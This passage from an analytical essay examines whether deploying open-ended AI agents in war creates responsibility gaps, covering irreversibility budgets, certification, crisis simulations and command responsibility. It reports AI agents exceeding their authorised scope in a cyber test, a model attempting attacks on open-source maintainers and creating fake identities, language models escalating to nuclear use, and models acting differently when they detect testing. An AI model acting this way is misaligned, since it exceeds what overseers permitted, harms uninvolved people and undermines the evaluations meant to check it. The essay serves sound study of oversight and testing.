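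People also don't hold the officer who issued the radio responsible for everything said over it. They blame the person who gave the order. The comparison supports the view that there is no responsibility gap when a person properly checks an agent's output before acting on it, but the responsibility comes from that person's decision, not from the deployer's acceptance of an envelope.

### A budget for irreversible steps

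Sahoo accepts that minor steps can add up to something nobody can undo, and proposes to keep a running total. Each tool call *a* has a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible its consequences are. A search that only reads a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. After *t* calls the agent has used

*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ).

The commander sets a budget for the mission. When the total reaches that budget, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. The agent must also show its planned calls and their projected total so that the operator can step in earlier.

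In Sahoo's invented mission at the river crossing, each of eight drones has a budget of 5.0 and the group shares a cap of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group has to pause once the drones have used an average of 3.125 each. The shared cap prevents a large group from doing extensive irreversible damage while each drone stays within its own budget.

The budget works best against long sequences of small steps. If moving a drone scored 0.1, an agent with a budget of 5.0 would pause after 50 moves, but the agent in the drone case needed only one move. The same budget would let an agent transmit five weapon releases before pausing, so it can't replace a ban on access to weapons.

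The scores also have to be set before the mission. Sahoo makes developers responsible for building the classification and procurement agencies responsible for verifying it. To score a drone move correctly, both would have to know what harm it could do, which the deployer doesn't know. A fixed score for each type of tool call can't reflect the situation, since moving the same drone at nine o'clock might have harmed nobody. Adding up the agent's scores doesn't help either, because the total leaves out the other unit's strike.

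Sahoo's classification is supposed to reflect how many people or things a call affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it, so developers could give a high score to moving a drone that another unit relies on. But the software would have to identify those drones, and if it could do that, it could simply refuse to move them. Developers could instead give every move a high score, but then the agent would keep stopping to ask for permission. Sahoo lists calibration as an unsolved problem. A commander can tell from the budget how much the agent can do before a person has to look at it again, but not what harm it may have done by then.

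### Certified envelopes

A commander might rely on experts to certify an agent's limits instead of working them out herself. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that commanders state what they want to achieve and leave the execution to machines within "certified and bounded behaviour and performance envelopes". They want designers to build in constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and military doctrine, rather than try to predict each action, which they think may be impossible.

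They illustrate the proposal with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. She learns of this partway through and approves.

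Hepworth and colleagues present this as good judgment, and it may well have saved the soldier. But it poses a problem for the premise, because the vehicle relaxed a limit when it lost contact with the person who had set it. If the commander believed that the vehicle would never exceed 5 percent without her approval, the vehicle could do more than she had accepted. Even if the certificate had included a warning that the vehicle may relax its limits when communications fail, she would also have needed to know how far it might go, since a detour through a crowded village that draws enemy fire is more serious than a 7 percent detour.

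Hepworth and colleagues also hold a no-gap view. They argue that a chain of human decisions leads up to every deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Human decisions plausibly do lead up to every deployment, but this shows only that there are people who might be responsible, not that any of them knew enough to be fairly blamed.

A certificate could supply that knowledge if it described harms as well as behaviors. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of safety checks for agents, uses "certified" only relative to fixed definitions of a violation or stated statistical assumptions, not to mean safe in general. If the drone agent's certifiers had defined a violation as leaving the sector or crashing, their certificate could have been correct even though the people on the bus died.

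The certifiers would also need evidence about how often the agent fails. In commercial aviation, manufacturers must show that aircraft meet safety constraints for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose an army wanted only 95 percent confidence that an agent causes a serious accident in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. It would need about 3,000 test missions without an accident, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real missions and that the agent is equally likely to fail in each, which is doubtful for an agent with a memory. The army would also have to repeat the tests for each new language model, unless the certificate covered only outer limits that work with any model.

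It is also unclear how to test whether a machine has understood an order. According to Hepworth and colleagues, researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined it for machines. Certifying that an agent will interpret "threat" as its commander does would require such a definition, unlike certifying a vehicle's top speed.

### How much open-endedness survives

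Hepworth and colleagues write that a robot with few possible actions in very constrained settings will be of little use to a commander, though it may be useful to the troops. This suggests a dilemma for the no-gap argument, because limits tight enough to make the envelope known might also remove the reason for using an agent.

The trade-off is sometimes milder. When *Soteria* checked plans in advance, agents broke none of the written rules and completed more of their tasks, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. Rules can help an agent by catching bad plans early. But these rules existed before the agent started work, and people had to check them by hand. The results show that an agent can be both restricted and useful where someone can say beforehand what it must not do, and that is difficult in war.

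An agent can keep much of its freedom if the limits apply to its connections with other people and systems. Suppose no other unit had been allowed to rely on the commander's four drones. The agent could have moved them in any order, for reasons nobody had anticipated, without depriving anyone of warning. The commander would still have had to consider crashes and false reports, but those are kinds of harm she can describe and weigh. With suitable controls on who acts on the reports, the bounded-envelope premise could be true of this agent even though its plans remain open-ended.

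Under this policy, the drone above the road would not have been available, and the agent might have lost the two vehicles in the wood. An army that adopted it would have to buy more drones and leave some idle while other units needed them. It would also give up much of what the US military wants from agents, because an agent that coordinates a mixed fleet or supports targeting has to use things that others depend on and send information to people who act on it. For such an agent, limits can restore the premise only if someone has identified the important dependencies and keeps that list current during the operation. The agent can then choose freely among the remaining options, but it can no longer use every drone that looks idle.

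## What experiments, incidents and tests show about agents and their limits

A commander can choose sensible limits for an agent only if she knows roughly how it behaves, and armies normally find that out by testing. Few tests of military agents are public, so the closest evidence comes from simulated crises, in which language models play national leaders or their advisers, and from cybersecurity tests, in which agents have working tools and a boundary they are supposed to stay within.

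### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which copies of a language model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences, and its description was added to the next day's prompt. The researchers ran each of five models, all long since superseded, ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

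Rivera and colleagues gave every action a score, from −2 for an act that reduces tension to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half from one day to the next, and they found no reliable pattern for predicting these jumps. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, they made up about 7 percent.

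All these actions were on a list that the researchers had written, so they knew from the start that a nuclear strike was possible, but they could not tell when one would happen. This ignorance of the odds weakens the bounded-envelope premise less than ignorance of what kinds of harm are possible would.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options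 that involved giving something up.

GPT-5.2 changed the most from one setting to another. Payne rated actions on a scale where nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert, starts at 125, tactical nuclear use starts at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest rating in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. An officer who had watched only the games without a deadline would, if anything, have thought the model too timid. Payne concludes that testers have to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. He concedes that each deadline came with its own scenario, so he can't fully separate their effects. The sample of 21 games is also small.

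Models reached all-out nuclear war, 1,000 on the simulation's scale, three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, but the simulation raised both to 1,000 under a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. As with the drone above the road, the worst result came from a combination, here of the model's choice and a simulated accident, so a record of GPT-5.2's choices alone would not have included all-out war.

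In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose what to strike in 90 simulated conflicts. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A simulated score for civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a short test would have made the models look more careful than they were over a whole conflict. Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

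### Changes that should not matter

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the advice those humans receive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, and put every question to every model five times with the answers in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses.

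The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of their responses on escalation, which seems to contradict Payne. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. His games averaged nearly 16 turns, with both sides acting on each, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

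1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47.

That is about half of Payne's 95 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of models and scenarios, and from the pressure of a contest where each side reacts to the other.

When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often, so a deployer can't take consistency as a sign of safety.

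A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so some variation in its answers is by design. An army could reduce this randomness, but the answers would still depend on the wording of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. In one scenario, where the country was already winning without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English, the English figure rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, it was 37 percent.

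Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language, which made them more predictable than Claude Sonnet but hardly safer. This is a problem for the bounded-envelope premise because a deployer would have no reason to think that the language of the analysis mattered. She might test an agent in English and then use it with an ally whose staff work in another language.

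Multiple-choice questions also hide some of the variation in models' answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had five models write recommendations in their own words, and found that the answers differed far more than rewording could explain. The answers were more consistent when the question concerned a specific incident, possibly because fewer responses were reasonable. This gives some support to the view that a well-defined task makes an agent's behavior easier to predict.

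Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 in the other areas, such as arms control. The researchers read the alternatives that the models proposed and could match most of them to an option already on the list. The models had usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms for growing awareness, these were mostly refinements, not expansions. Experts describing what a model might recommend had covered the main possibilities, at least for questions they had written themselves.

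### Agents that left their assigned scope

Cybersecurity tests provide evidence of what agents do rather than what they recommend. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent), an agent also took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American, which puts the number of models at seven, reported that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

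The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment. According to OpenAI, this access let them download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. UK AISI identifies this omission as a possible contributing cause. It is also unclear how the agents would have behaved if the instructions had stated plainly that the people online were real. The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls it uncertain how far the model recognized that they were.

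UK AISI was the deployer in this case. Its staff test these models for a living, yet they expected a narrower range of behavior than they got. They knew, as everybody does, that an agent with internet access can do whatever its software allows online, but that description is too coarse to be useful. Learning what the agents had done gave the institute a new reason to stop, and it declared a security incident. So the claim that the deployer knew what it was accepting was false in this case. The incident still doesn't support a responsibility gap, because the institute chose to leave the connection open, and most people would expect it to answer for the results.

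One set of tests can also give a better impression of a model than another. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Socket, which sells software security and so has an interest in such stories, points out that OpenAI's system card, its report on safety tests, also describes independent evaluations of Astra. In these, the model attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. A deployer who had seen only the 0 percent figure might not have expected the behavior found in the independent evaluations.

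These rates don't carry over to an agent that points cameras. The testers told their agents to attack something, switched off safeguards in some runs, and chose tasks hard enough that going out of scope might help. An agent with four drones and a database has no open internet to use. The tests are much more relevant to the network protection agents that Army Cyber Command has mapped out, because those agents would use similar tools on similar systems.

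Some of the reasons for the failures do apply to other military agents. UK AISI described one boundary in words but enforced a wider one, and some agents did things that the description ruled out but the enforcement allowed. A commander creates the same mismatch if she tells an agent to use only idle drones but gives it access to all of them. She should judge the possible harm by what the software permits, not by what she has asked for.

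### What a run of successful trials establishes

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) claims that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This is plausible if verifying means ruling out every such decision, but testers usually show only that failures are probably rarer than a given rate.

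As with the 3,000 missions needed for a certificate, the calculation starts from the chance of a clean record. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* trials. After 300 trials without a failure, testers usually ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a result fell to 5 percent, so they solve

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05,

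which gives *p* ≈ 0.01. If the agent failed more often than about once in 100 tasks, a clean record of 300 trials would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Statisticians call this figure a 95 percent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials don't show that.

An agent that fails in 1 percent of tasks has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of failing at least once in 100 tasks. If it handled 342 tasks a day, the average pace of the strikes that Maven supported, it would fail three or four times a day. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for other numbers of trials.

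| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in 100 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes in ten runs of the scenario with no incident. As the first row shows, this establishes little, because the result would not have been surprising even if GPT-4 launched a strike in a quarter of all such runs.

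The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the tasks the agent will later do, and Touchent's results show that the upper bound can be far too low when they don't. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended no launches in 90 runs, split equally among English, Japanese and French. For those three languages, the calculation puts the upper bound on the launch rate at 3.3 percent. In Portuguese, the model recommended a launch in 30 percent of runs.

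Testers of a narrow weapon can try to match its conditions of use. They know that Wood's anti-tank weapon will encounter vehicles on various kinds of ground, in various weather, with and without farm machinery nearby. They may miss something, but they know what to look for. An open-ended agent may receive an order that nobody thought of during testing. Testers can sample from the orders they expect, but the upper bound then applies only to those orders, however many trials of the same kind they run.

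The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is also doubtful. In the data-fusion design that Davidovic sketches, a language model describes the situation, such as that the system is tracking trucks in an area without roads or power. Other parts of the agent use this description to interpret conflicting readings, such as a radar speed of 45 miles per hour and a camera speed of 38 for the same vehicle. If the description is wrong, every later step may be wrong for the same reason. A mission with 100 steps could then go perfectly or fail at many steps, which is worse for planning than an occasional isolated error.

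An agent may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is in a test. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can establish. Weapons testers have rarely had to worry about this, because a missile can't detect that it is on a test range.

A more basic problem is deciding what to count as a failure. Suppose testers had run the drone case 300 times in a simulator before the operation, with six vehicles, four drones and a wood. Each time, the agent loses two vehicles, moves a drone and finds them again, so the testers record 300 successes and report that the agent loses track of vehicles in fewer than 1 percent of missions. None of the simulated drones was guarding anyone, because nobody thought to put another unit's strike plan into the simulator. The trials would have been numerous and realistic in most respects,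 but the testers would have counted the move that led to 30 deaths as a success every time.

Testing can therefore give only limited support to the bounded-envelope premise. Trials are good at estimating the odds of harms the testers have already thought of. They can also reveal harms the testers didn't anticipate, as UK AISI found, but only if the test environment contains whatever the agent might affect and someone looks at more than the score.

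### Weapons reviews and predictability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the protocol's parties to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its armed forces review weapons under their own rules.

A reviewer can do this for the anti-tank weapon by concluding, for example, that its use is lawful at night and away from construction sites. To review an open-ended agent this way, he would need to know the circumstances in which commanders will use it and what it will do in them. He could approve it only for certain tasks and tools, but that would be a narrower system than the one the army wanted. Article 36 also requires review of any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and states can disagree about whether an agent that only drafts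 plans is one.

Reviewers could test a model's legal knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) put 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations to 21 commercial models, and found what it calls critical gaps. A model that fails such a test is a poor candidate for military work. But passing would be weak evidence about how an agent will behave. An agent can know the rule on protecting civilians and still fail to notice where civilians are, and the agent in the drone case broke no rule that a question could have covered.

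As Wood notes, the 2023 text of US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give clear feedback on their status. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for further testing when a system changes. If a system received a new language model every month, testing would be almost continuous. But much planning and sensor software may fall outside the directive, and a review the White House ordered in 2026 could change the requirements.

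At the United Nations, the expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in its draft text. Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political, and he sees the new one as a development of the same idea. Neither phrase specifies how predictable a weapon has to be. "Context-appropriate" plausibly allows a higher failure rate over open sea than in a city, which makes sense for a weapon whose failures affect only its surroundings. It isn't clear which context counts for an agent whose actions affect people elsewhere, such as the drone agent, which was working in a wood with no civilians in it.

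None of these instruments sets a maximum failure rate, such as one in 1,000 missions. This is understandable, because the acceptable rate depends on the consequences of a failure and on the alternative. But a reviewer with 300 successful trials still has to decide whether a possible failure rate of 1 percent is low enough, and whether the trials tested the right things.

### Prohibition or better testing

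In 2025, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed prohibiting generative AI, including language models, in any form of weapon control. She argues that these systems are unreliable and can produce fluent but false statements, which makes them unfit for work in which an error can kill people.

The simulated crises give Cummings some support. A system that recommends a nuclear threat one time and restraint the next, in reply to the same question, should not direct weapons. But newer models may be more consistent, and engineers can improve reliability. Open-ended tasks would remain a problem even with a very reliable model, because testers still could not try it on orders that nobody has given yet. Cummings's proposal might also miss the cases that most challenge the bounded-envelope premise. The agent that moved the drone controlled no weapon, so the prohibition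 would cover it only if a government read "any form" broadly enough.

Her opponents can make a reasonable case that testing is enough. Agents are much cheaper to test than missiles, since a simulated mission uses computing time and no explosives. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses, and no army could fire that many missiles in trials. If an agent completed 54,000 realistic and independent missions without a serious failure, the upper bound on its rate of serious failure would be about 1 in 18,000, which may be better than anyone can show for the staff who do the same work now. Testers could randomly generate missions that include other units, outdated schedules and buses full of refugees, and so find combinations that no planner would have listed. They could also add failures that occurred in use to the tests for the next version.

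This case is strongest for an agent that repeats the same kind of task in conditions a simulator can reproduce, such as allocating surveillance flights among units that all enter their needs in one system. Trials of such an agent can resemble real use, and testers can see everyone its choices affect. The case is weakest for an agent that takes new orders from many commanders and draws on whatever it is connected to. Even then, a deployer who has tested thoroughly knows more than one who hasn't, and would have a better defense if something unforeseen went wrong.

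People may be able to make up for some of what testing misses. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a soldier can responsibly use a system he doesn't fully understand if he has good character, trained judgment and minimal knowledge of how it works. An experienced officer often sees that something is wrong before he can say why, and no one can reduce this ability to a set of rules. The paper adds that judgment can run out, so armies should save it for the decisions that need it.

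Wood and Rebera give the example of software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The user may have had no way to foresee the mistake, but he looks at the video, sees no weapon and does not act on the flag. An autonomous weapon running the same software would leave no time for this check. Wood and Rebera grant that it may then be impossible to set suitable limits beforehand, because users may not know which mistakes could occur. This concession is significant because Wood's earlier defense of autonomous weapons depended on limits set before launch. In the drone case, good judgment might have made the commander uneasy about sharing drones with other units, but it would not have been enough for her to know that a strike depended on the drone above the road.

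## Whether commanding an agent is like commanding a soldier

An officer can't list everything her soldiers might do either. A private guarding a bridge might fall asleep, let a smuggler through, shoot a driver who fails to stop, or think of a way to delay the enemy that appears in no manual. Yet few people think that an army creates responsibility gaps by fielding soldiers. This suggests a parity objection:

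1. No officer knows a soldier's envelope.
2. Fielding soldiers does not create responsibility gaps.
3. Therefore an army can avoid such gaps without knowing the envelope of whatever it fields.

According to the objection, the bounded-envelope premise may be false of open-ended agents, but this doesn't matter. The conclusion follows, but it doesn't settle whether whatever prevents responsibility gaps with soldiers is also present with agents.

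Himmelreich also compares an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier, since both can decide and act. He thinks there is good reason to hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, and quotes a US Army regulation that makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". His larger aim is to support the idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that artillery, bombers and precision weapons had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure that governs it.

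Himmelreich acknowledges that his model of an army is idealized. It assumes that officers at the same level control separate domains. In the drone case, two officers relied on the same drone without knowing about each other, so it is unclear which of them was in command of what went wrong.

### Orders that leave the means open

Western armies encourage their soldiers to use initiative, a philosophy called mission command. Hepworth and colleagues trace it back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and her subordinates work out the rest. Suppose she orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn so that the brigade can withdraw. He finds the bridge already destroyed and the enemy launching boats a mile downstream, so he moves his platoon there without asking, because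 that does what she wanted even though it departs from the wording of her order.

An agent that takes orders in ordinary language looks a lot like this lieutenant. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. The answer is "yes" for competence and risk acceptance, "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative, and "no" for mutual trust. A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust her in return.

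It isn't obvious that responsibility requires trust in both directions. The mixed result for shared understanding matters more. The commander doesn't know what the lieutenant will do at the river, but she has good reason to think he won't drive refugees into the water to block the boats. She didn't have to mention this, because she can rely on him to rule out most of what she would rule out. With soldiers, shared understanding partly substitutes for the known envelope that commanders rely on with weapons.

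In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, uses command as a model for controlling machines. Miller argues that commanders control operations through rules of engagement, boundaries and timing, and have never controlled each pull of a trigger. On this view, an autonomous weapon would be under meaningful human control if commanders could understand its capabilities and limitations, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. The first condition reintroduces much of the bounded-envelope premise. Miller's example is also a narrow weapon, an anti-tank system much like Wood's.

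### Who answers when a soldier does wrong

Suppose a well-trained private with a clean record leaves his post and murders a family, and his lieutenant had no warning. Nobody has to blame the lieutenant to avoid a responsibility gap, because the private can be blamed, tried and punished. The second claim in the parity objection is true largely because soldiers, unlike language-model agents, are responsible for what they do. The objection therefore doesn't show that a superior is responsible for whatever an unpredictable subordinate does.

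Schulzke argues that the chain of command distributes responsibility for autonomous weapons, as it does for soldiers. But a private who carries out an order is responsible for his part in it. If an agent replaces him, someone else has to take responsibility for that part, even though everyone else in the chain may have acted carefully.

Commanding a machine would again be like commanding a soldier if machines could themselves be responsible for their actions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes this idea seriously as an answer to Sparrow. Himmelreich assumes the more common view that machines can act without being responsible for their actions.

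Soldiers aren't always responsible for the harm they do, as a supporter of parity might point out. If a private with no history of illness has a psychotic episode and shoots a farmer, perhaps neither he nor his officer is to blame. People would call this a tragedy, but they wouldn't propose abolishing infantry. This is a good reason to think that armies can tolerate an occasional gap in responsibility, but it doesn't show that there is no gap. Such episodes are also rare among soldiers, whereas an agent can never answer for the harm it does.

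Himmelreich offers a more exact test, by which a responsibility gap exists only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Suppose a corporal, rather than an agent, had moved the drone away from the road. She had the same database, saw the drone circling over an empty road, and had no reason to suspect a strike. She would probably be blameless, and the deaths on the bus would be an accident, not a responsibility gap. But a careful corporal might have radioed the unit using the drone before she took it. If people would blame her for failing to ask, the deaths would be a responsibility gap after all. The answer depends on what a sensible person in her place would have known to do, which is the sort of thing soldiers learn from serving together.

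### How much understanding an agent shares

The law of war relies on this kind of understanding. Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, explains that the law regulates soldiers through training and the threat of punishment. The training assumes that recruits have common sense, can apply general rules to new situations, and have the basic morality that comes with growing up in a society. Crootof thought autonomous weapons would be only as sensible, flexible and moral as their data and code made them.

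Language models have narrowed this difference. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can usually explain why soldiers must spare an ambulance, or why an order to clear a building is not an order to demolish it. Hepworth and colleagues describe machine understanding as more deterministic and binary than human understanding, a description that fits older software better than language models.

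An agent that can explain a rule may still fail to act on it. Crootof mentions systems that surprised their programmers by ignoring limits that seemed too obvious to state. The agents that UK AISI tested in July did something similar when they took unsanctioned action against real people online. A human contractor given the same incomplete instructions would probably have known not to do this. A soldier may also fear a court martial or the contempt of his friends, which makes some acts unlikely even if nobody has forbidden them. An agent has no career or friendships to protect, so its officer has to rely on its training and on external limits.

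Officers also learn how far to trust a soldier by watching him. A colonel who sees that a captain is cautious in English can expect him to be cautious in Japanese. Touchent's results suggest that this kind of inference is unsafe with a language model.

Because an agent writes like a person, the officer commanding it may overestimate how much of her understanding it shares. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites a study in which Dutch defense ministry staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. The United Nations expert group has warned against treating autonomous weapons as if they were human.

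### Copies of one model

Soldiers also differ from each other, so they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 patrols receive the same order and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, one patrol will misread it on average, and the chance that ten or more will is about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose that copies of a single model lead the patrols, and that a flaw in the model affects either all of them or none. The average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 patrols misread the order.

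Real cases fall somewhere between fully independent errors and fully shared ones. Soldiers who hear the same bad briefing can all go wrong together, while copies of a model receive different information and choose their words partly at random. But copies share more than soldiers do, so asking a second copy to check the first is a weaker safeguard than asking a second soldier. However, engineers who find a flaw can correct every copy at once, while an army has to retrain its soldiers in groups, and some of them will forget.

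### Command responsibility in law

The law has its own rule about superiors, known as command responsibility. Spadaro finds its first treaty form in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors if:

- they knew that he was committing or about to commit it, or had information that should have led them to this conclusion; and
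- they did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

Article 87 of the protocol obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and other persons under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The statutes of international criminal courts make individual superiors liable for similar failures.

This rule is much narrower than the Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes. Under it, the lieutenant whose private murdered a family is not liable for a crime she had no reason to expect, provided that she reports it and does what she can to have him punished. But the rule supports part of the parity objection, because a superior who ignores a warning about something her soldiers are doing can become responsible even if she never knew everything they might do.

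It is doubtful whether the rule can apply to an agent. Spadaro argues that a subordinate has to be a person. The International Criminal Court's signs of effective control include the power to promote and discipline subordinates, which makes no sense for a machine. Spadaro discusses two legal scholars, Buchan and Tsagourias, who disagree. They point out that a commander can withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon and limit its targets and where and when it operates, much as she can with soldiers. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates.

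Command responsibility also requires that the subordinate commit a crime. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and Crootof judged that no existing weapon could act with either. Buchan and Tsagourias think the outward act, such as an attack on civilians, is enough. They draw a comparison with cases in which a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental incapacity, but the superior is still liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro answers that excuses arise only in exceptional circumstances, while a machine can never have the required state of mind. Spadaro's answer seems right, and it matches the moral difference between a soldier's psychotic episode and an agent's ordinary operation.

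Superiors must also punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, but no court can try a machine. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or switching off a weapon would serve any of the purposes of punishment. Switching it off does serve one of them, preventing further harm, but it doesn't express blame or deter other weapons.

The commander in the drone case would not be liable under the rule even if a corporal had moved the drone, because moving a camera is not a war crime and the corporal did not intend to harm anyone. Proposals to extend command responsibility to machines mostly address weapons that attack the wrong people, and would do little about agents that contribute to a death indirectly. The existing rule still applies to the people who work with an agent. If an operator deliberately uses one to find civilians to attack, a superior who knows this and does nothing can be liable.

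Crootof also opposes extending the rule, because it would be unjust to convict commanders for actions they could neither predict nor punish. She would make states strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault. Victims could then claim compensation from the state, but the state might be paying for an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

Miller is more optimistic because commanders have a duty to investigate. If a satellite-guided bomb misses its target through an unexpected error, the commander may have done nothing unlawful. But if she keeps using such bombs without finding out why, she can be criminally liable when it happens again. Miller concludes that an autonomous weapon's action can be unforeseeable only the first time.

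This works well for a bomb, whose next error will probably resemble the last one. With an open-ended agent, it is harder to say what counts as the same failure. After the deaths on the bus, commanders would know that an agent can take away a drone that somebody else's strike depends on, but not that it can also crowd a medic off the radio channel. Copies of the agent might also cause the first kind of failure in several units before anyone investigated it. Miller accepts that investigators need AI whose reasons they can reconstruct, and that without such AI commanders may have to restrict a weapon severely or stop using it.

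### The working dog

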